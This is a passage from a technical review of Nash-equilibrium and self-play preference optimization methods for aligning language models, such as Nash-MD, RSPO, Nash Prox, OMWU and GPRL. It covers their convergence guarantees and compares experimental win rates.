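where π_θ is the network being trained and P̂ is the estimate. The one half stands in for log Zₜ, which is close to γ/2 when γ is small. If a response wins 80% of its comparisons and γ is 2, the loss pushes the network to make it e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 times as likely.

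Zₜ cancels in the difference between two responses' log ratios, so a loss based on that difference doesn't need to approximate it. Direct Nash Optimization and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization, both from 2024, use contrastive losses of this kind, which closely resemble DPO. Tang and colleagues object that such a loss controls only the gap between the two responses. If the probability of the preferred response falls from 10% to 5% and that of the other response from 10% to 1%, the loss improves even though the preferred response has become less likely.

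Online IPO uses single verdicts instead of estimated win rates. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* introduced it as the online version of an earlier offline loss. Let p be 1 if a wins and 0 if b wins, with both responses drawn from the current policy. The loss for the regularized game is

(log[π_θ(a)/π_ref(a)] − log[π_θ(b)/π_ref(b)] − η · [p − 1/2])².

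For a fixed response a, the average of p over many opponents b is a's win rate against the current policy. Setting the average gradient to zero therefore gives the equation for the KL equilibrium, even though a single comparison doesn't give a win rate. Tiapkin and colleagues show that, apart from a constant and a limit on extreme values, this contrastive loss has the same gradients as ordinary policy-gradient self-play with two responses per prompt, which rewards a model for beating itself.

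### Nash-MD and its mixed opponent

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* changes the opponent. Its algorithm, Nash-MD, first mixes the current policy with the reference:

mₜ(a) ∝ πₜ(a)^(1−γ/η) · π_ref(a)^(γ/η).

This is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. If the current policy splits 90 to 10 between two responses and the reference splits 50 to 50, mixing them with equal weight gives 75 to 25. The learner then updates from the mixture and also plays against it:

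πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ mₜ(a) · exp(γ · P(a ≻ mₜ)).

Plain mirror descent also starts from mₜ, but it uses win rates against πₜ. Using the same policy in both places simplifies the proof. The errors combine into 1/2 − J_η(π⋆, mₜ), where π⋆ is now the regularized equilibrium. This quantity can't be positive, because no opponent earns more than one half against π⋆. What remains is

KL(π⋆ ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − γ/η) · KL(π⋆ ‖ πₜ) + 2γ².

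With steps that shrink over time, the distance after T updates is at most 8η²/(T + 1). This last-iterate convergence bound doesn't depend on the number of responses or on how rarely the reference gives some of them. By contrast, Shani and colleagues' guarantee for plain mirror descent depends on the reference's smallest nonzero probability, which is tiny for a language model.

The bound is loose when the penalty is weak. In the experiments, 1/η was 0.008, so η was 125 and the bound after 10,000 updates is 12.5. A response that the policy gives 270,000 times less often than the equilibrium policy contributes a term of 12.5 to the average in the KL divergence.

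The language-model version also departs from the theorem. It takes one gradient step per batch instead of solving each update exactly. Sampling whole texts from the geometric mixture is impractical, so it mixes the next-token probabilities of the current model and the fixed reference, which gives a different distribution over texts. The mixing weight becomes a separate setting, from 0 for self-play to 1 for training against the reference.

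The experiments used a summarization task. All policies started from the same fine-tuned T5X-L model and trained for 10,000 steps. The preference model had three billion parameters and learned from about 93,000 human comparisons. It agreed with human raters on about 78% of a test set, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size, which trained the RLHF baseline. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged the finished policies on 2,000 samples per pair. The table shows how they did against the RLHF policy:

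| Policy | Weight of reference in opponent | Regularized payoff under training model | Win rate under PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 0.741 | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD | 12.5% | 0.769 | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD | 50% | 0.661 | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD | 75% | 0.340 | 28.4% |
| Best response to reference | 100% | 0.167 | 14.8% |

Self-play's large lead under the training preferences disappears when another model judges the summaries. The payoffs in the third column include penalties, so part of self-play's lead may reflect the RLHF policy's distance from the reference rather than the quality of its summaries. Nash-MD with a weight of 12.5% keeps a clear lead, but it is the best of six mixing weights. A weight of 25% gives 51.9% and a weight of 37.5% gives 56.1%, an uneven pattern that suggests some variation between training runs.

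The best-response policy was trained to maximize its regularized payoff against the reference, but it reached only 0.933, while the best Nash-MD policy reached 0.986 against the same opponent. This shortfall makes the best-response policy weaker evidence for the equilibrium target than it seems. The paper suggests that the policy overfitted to the preference model, but overfitting should have raised its training payoff. A weak opponent may instead give too little training signal, since almost every response soon beats it.

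The paper's stated purpose is to show that Nash-MD works on a language model. It doesn't claim that Nash-MD is better than RLHF, and it warns that the comparison also depends on the quality of the preference and reward models.

### Keeping the penalty in the loss

Much of the self-play work from 2024, including SPPO, had no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. RSPO, from Tang and colleagues, adds one directly to the SPPO loss. Unlike Nash-MD, it doesn't need samples from a mixture policy, so the penalty can use divergences other than KL.

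RSPO's last iterate converges to the regularized equilibrium under several conditions. The penalty must be curved at least as strongly as the distance that limits each step, the step size must not exceed the penalty's weight, and each update must use responses from the current policy. The guarantee follows from Sokota and colleagues' theorem on magnetic mirror descent. Forward KL violates the curvature condition, and Tang and colleagues offer this as the reason win rates fell as they increased its weight.

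In the Mistral experiment, PairRM compared five sampled responses per prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the tuned policies. The table breaks down the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by training round:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| RSPO, forward and reverse KL | 23.2% | 27.9% | 35.4% |

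Tang and colleagues ran their replication of SPPO for nine rounds to check whether it only needed more training. Its score peaked at 29.2% in the third round and then declined, which is consistent with over-optimization of PairRM. RSPO with reverse KL also produced more varied answers than SPPO. After three rounds, its self-BLEU score, which measures overlap among a model's answers to the same prompt, was 0.69, compared with 0.76 for SPPO.

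Comparing SPPO with RSPO is a fairly clean test of the penalty because they share the base model, prompts and preference model. It is a weaker test of the equilibrium target because both methods use the game. SimPO, an offline method that doesn't target an equilibrium, reached 32.1%, above SPPO and below RSPO.

### Solving a sequence of easier games

Tiapkin and colleagues analyze self-play for policies with trainable parameters, as in a neural network. They prove last-iterate convergence for Online IPO, but only when the penalty is strong enough. The opponent changes with every update, so the best response moves while the policy is still approaching it. A strong penalty limits this movement.

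They address this with the proximal point method. In round k, the learner solves the usual regularized game with an extra KL penalty that pulls the policy toward the latest one, π_k. The solution becomes π_{k+1}, and the penalty in the next round pulls toward that policy instead. Once the policy stops changing, the extra penalty has no effect, so the limit is the equilibrium of the original regularized game.

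Suppose η is 5, so the original penalty has weight 0.2. Adding an extra term with weight 0.8 brings the total to 1, which makes each round as easy to solve as a game with η = 1. If every round is solved exactly, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is guaranteed to shrink by a factor of at least 1.125 per round, so after 20 rounds it is less than a tenth of its initial value. A heavier extra term makes each round easier but requires more rounds.

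COMAL, a related method from 2024, also penalizes distance from the latest policy, but it doesn't keep the original reference policy, so its target is the equilibrium of the game without a penalty.

With the proximal term, the proof of last-iterate convergence no longer needs a strong original penalty. It still assumes that small gradients imply a small dual gap, up to an error that depends on what the network can represent, and it requires the batches of comparisons to grow during training. Reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons for a single prompt and 1/ε⁴ across prompts, unless stronger assumptions hold. Halving the gap across prompts could therefore take 16 times as many comparisons.

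The practical version, Nash Prox, pulls the policy toward a running average of its own recent weights instead of solving separate rounds. Tiapkin and colleagues first tested it on synthetic games whose preferences follow a bilinear model with a matrix that varies by context. The possible responses in these games can be listed, so they could compute the dual gap directly. Averaged over 25 runs, Nash Prox reached a lower gap than Nash-MD, Online IPO and the other baselines. Online DPO diverged. The baselines' gaps sometimes rose during training, as the theory allows when the penalty is weak.

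They then trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with a two-billion-parameter judge, and used a separate Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters to compare the results on new prompts. The table shows how often the method in the row beat the one in the column:

| | Starting model | Online IPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 93.6% | – | 47.2% |
| Online DPO | 93.3% | 52.8% | – |
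| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 56.3% | 53.4% |

The 99.9% confidence intervals for comparisons between trained models extend about 1.7 points on either side, so Nash Prox has a small but clear lead. But Online DPO, which assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, also beat Online IPO, which targets the equilibrium. The target alone therefore doesn't determine which method wins. Nash Prox differs from Online IPO mainly in its extra pull toward recent weights, so the gain more likely comes from more stable training.

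This comparison leaves out Nash-MD and EGPO, a method that looks ahead before each update. Tiapkin and colleagues estimated that each configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours with the available code.

### Looking one step ahead

Optimistic methods correct the circling without a penalty. The learner takes a trial step using the most recent payoffs and measures the payoffs against the trial policy. It then returns to where it started and takes the real step using the new payoffs, so it responds to where the opponent is heading. In the cyclic example with γ = 1, a plain update near the even split increases the distance from it by about 3%, while optimistic updates eventually reduce that distance by about 3% each.

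Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study the optimistic version of multiplicative weights (OMWU). They compare how many updates different algorithms need to bring the dual gap of the game without a penalty down to δ, ignoring logarithmic factors in the slower rates:

| Algorithm | Updates needed | Which policy converges |
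|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, SPPO | 1/δ² | Average |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | 1/δ² | Last |
| ONPO | 1/δ | Average |
| EGPO | 1/δ | Last |
| OMWU | log(1/δ) | Last |

ONPO is the optimistic mirror descent method for language models that Yuheng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025. Because it converges faster, cutting the gap to a tenth takes 10 times as many updates instead of 100. OMWU converges linearly, meaning that each further tenfold reduction takes a fixed number of additional updates.

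OMWU's guarantee requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability, which means that every response must win exactly half the time against that equilibrium. One gibberish response that loses to everything else violates this condition, so the condition is unrealistic for whole texts. The guaranteed convergence speed also depends on the cube of the equilibrium's smallest probability. With 1,000 responses, this probability is at most 0.001 and its cube is at most one billionth. The proof also allows for a long initial phase in which the policy oscillates. Chen and colleagues consider their bounds loose, but they cite a result that OMWU's last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly depending on the game, even with two actions per player.

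Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on random games with 10 responses, and with 100 responses when a neural network represented the policy. In the smaller games, OMWU converged at the predicted linear rate, while the regularized methods leveled off at a gap set by their penalty. SPPO, Magnetic Preference Optimization and ONPO didn't converge. These three methods solve an inner optimization problem at each update, and Chen and colleagues gave them only 10 gradient steps for it, which may explain the failure. These results are weak evidence of how ONPO would perform on a language model. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test OMWU on a language model.

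### Bilinear scores as an online reward

The General Preference Model (GPM) splits its score into planes. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) keep these planes separate during training. Their method, GPRL, builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common online method that samples a group of responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

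GPRL samples eight responses to a prompt and computes each response's average score against the other seven in every plane. Within each plane, it subtracts the group's mean from these averages and divides by the standard deviation. It then adds up each response's scores across the planes, weighted by the GPM's weights for that prompt, and uses the total in place of GRPO's standardized reward.

Averaging raw scores against the policy's own samples would be self-play with log-odds as the payoff, but GPRL divides each plane's scores by their standard deviation, which changes the payoff. Suppose two planes have equal weight and standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.5. A response that averages +0.02 in the first and −0.5 in the second has a raw total of −0.48, so it tends to lose to the group. After rescaling, its total is 2 − 1 = +1, and GPRL reinforces it. The fixed point of this training therefore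 need not be the equilibrium of the learned preferences, and the paper includes no proposition that it is.

The rescaling is meant to keep any one quality, such as length, from dominating. GPRL also has a controller that tracks each plane's share of the variation between responses. When the shares drift too far from their initial values, the controller lowers the weight of the planes whose shares have grown and strengthens the KL penalty. Umer and colleagues give no convergence guarantee for this feedback loop and note that poor settings could make it oscillate.

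They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained a GPM and a Bradley–Terry reward model on the same comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo judged the tuned policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the length-controlled win rates after three epochs were as follows:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO with Bradley–Terry | 41.9% |
| GPRL, one plane | 44.2% |
| GPRL, three planes, rescaled together | About 52.5% |
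| GPRL, three planes, no controller | 52.8% |
| GPRL, full method | 56.5% |

This comparison with reward-based online training is closer than most because both methods use the same base model, prompts, comparison data and type of update. GPRL's answers were also shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens compared with 1,893. GPRL scored higher on WildBench, a set of real user requests (38.0 to 35.4), and on MT-Bench (8.33 to 7.69). On Arena-Hard, the scores of 1.3% and 0.8% differ by only two or three of the 500 prompts.

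The large margin on AlpacaEval has several possible causes, and cycles are unlikely to explain most of it. One plane is enough to represent the cycle of A, B and C, although Umer and colleagues describe the one-plane version as equivalent to a Bradley–Terry reward. Going from Bradley–Terry to one plane adds only 2.3 points. The other 12.3 come with three planes, which also add separate rescaling and a working controller. A better control would be to train several ordinary reward scores with the same rescaling and controller.

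GRPO with Bradley–Terry peaked before the third epoch and then declined, so using its best checkpoint would have narrowed the margin. The paper's results for SPPO and for Zhang and colleagues' GPO appear to come from the earlier GPM paper, since they match its figures down to the average response lengths. That would make them less closely matched comparisons than the GRPO baseline.

### Measuring distance from the equilibrium

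The language model experiments above measure win rates against a few existing policies rather than the dual gap. These win rates can show that a policy is far from equilibrium, but not that it is close.

The tournament in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* allows a partial check, because it includes regularized payoffs under the training preferences. Any opponent's payoff minus one half is a lower bound on a policy's dual gap. The best Nash-MD policy earned 0.769 against the RLHF policy, so the RLHF policy's gap in this game is at least 0.27. It earned 0.547 against the self-play policy, whose gap is therefore at least 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.03. None of the 13 other policies earned more than 0.471 against the best Nash-MD policy, so the tournament gives no positive lower bound on its gap, but none of them was trained specifically to beat it.

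A stronger test would be to freeze the finished policy and train a new model to exploit it under the same preferences and penalty. The new model's payoff would give a better lower limit on how exploitable the policy is. A failed exploiter wouldn't prove that the policy is at equilibrium, because such training can easily fall short, as it did for the best-response policy in the same tournament. The follower in Stackelberg learning wouldn't be a valid exploiter, because it sees the policy's answer before writing its own.

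The summarization, Mistral, Gemma and Llama experiments above used judges separate from the training judge for their main results, which guards against some over-optimization. But those judges were all language models, and they may share the training judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers.

### Fresh data or the equilibrium

Online training can improve results whatever the target, so isolating the target's effect requires comparing methods that both train online. In the Gemma experiment, Online DPO beat one equilibrium method and lost narrowly to another. On Mistral, SPPO beat iterative DPO by about six points after three rounds, and the penalty in RSPO added another seven. On the summarization task, only some mixing weights beat online reward learning. The method with the largest margin, in the Llama experiment, has no equilibrium guarantee.

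These comparisons rule out fresh data as the only explanation, but the methods differ in their losses, penalties and ways of stabilizing training as well as in their targets. If the judge's preferences rarely cycle, the two targets should favor similar responses on most prompts, and optimization would then explain even more of the difference in results.

A more decisive experiment would fit a reward model and a preference model to the same verdicts, then train one policy with each. Both policies would use the same sampling, update rule and amount of compute, but their penalties would be tuned separately. If the equilibrium target causes the gains, they should be largest on prompts where the judge's preferences cycle, such as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

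The experiments used policies with at most eight billion parameters, so they also don't show how much the choice of target matters for larger models, whose starting policies already give good answers more often.
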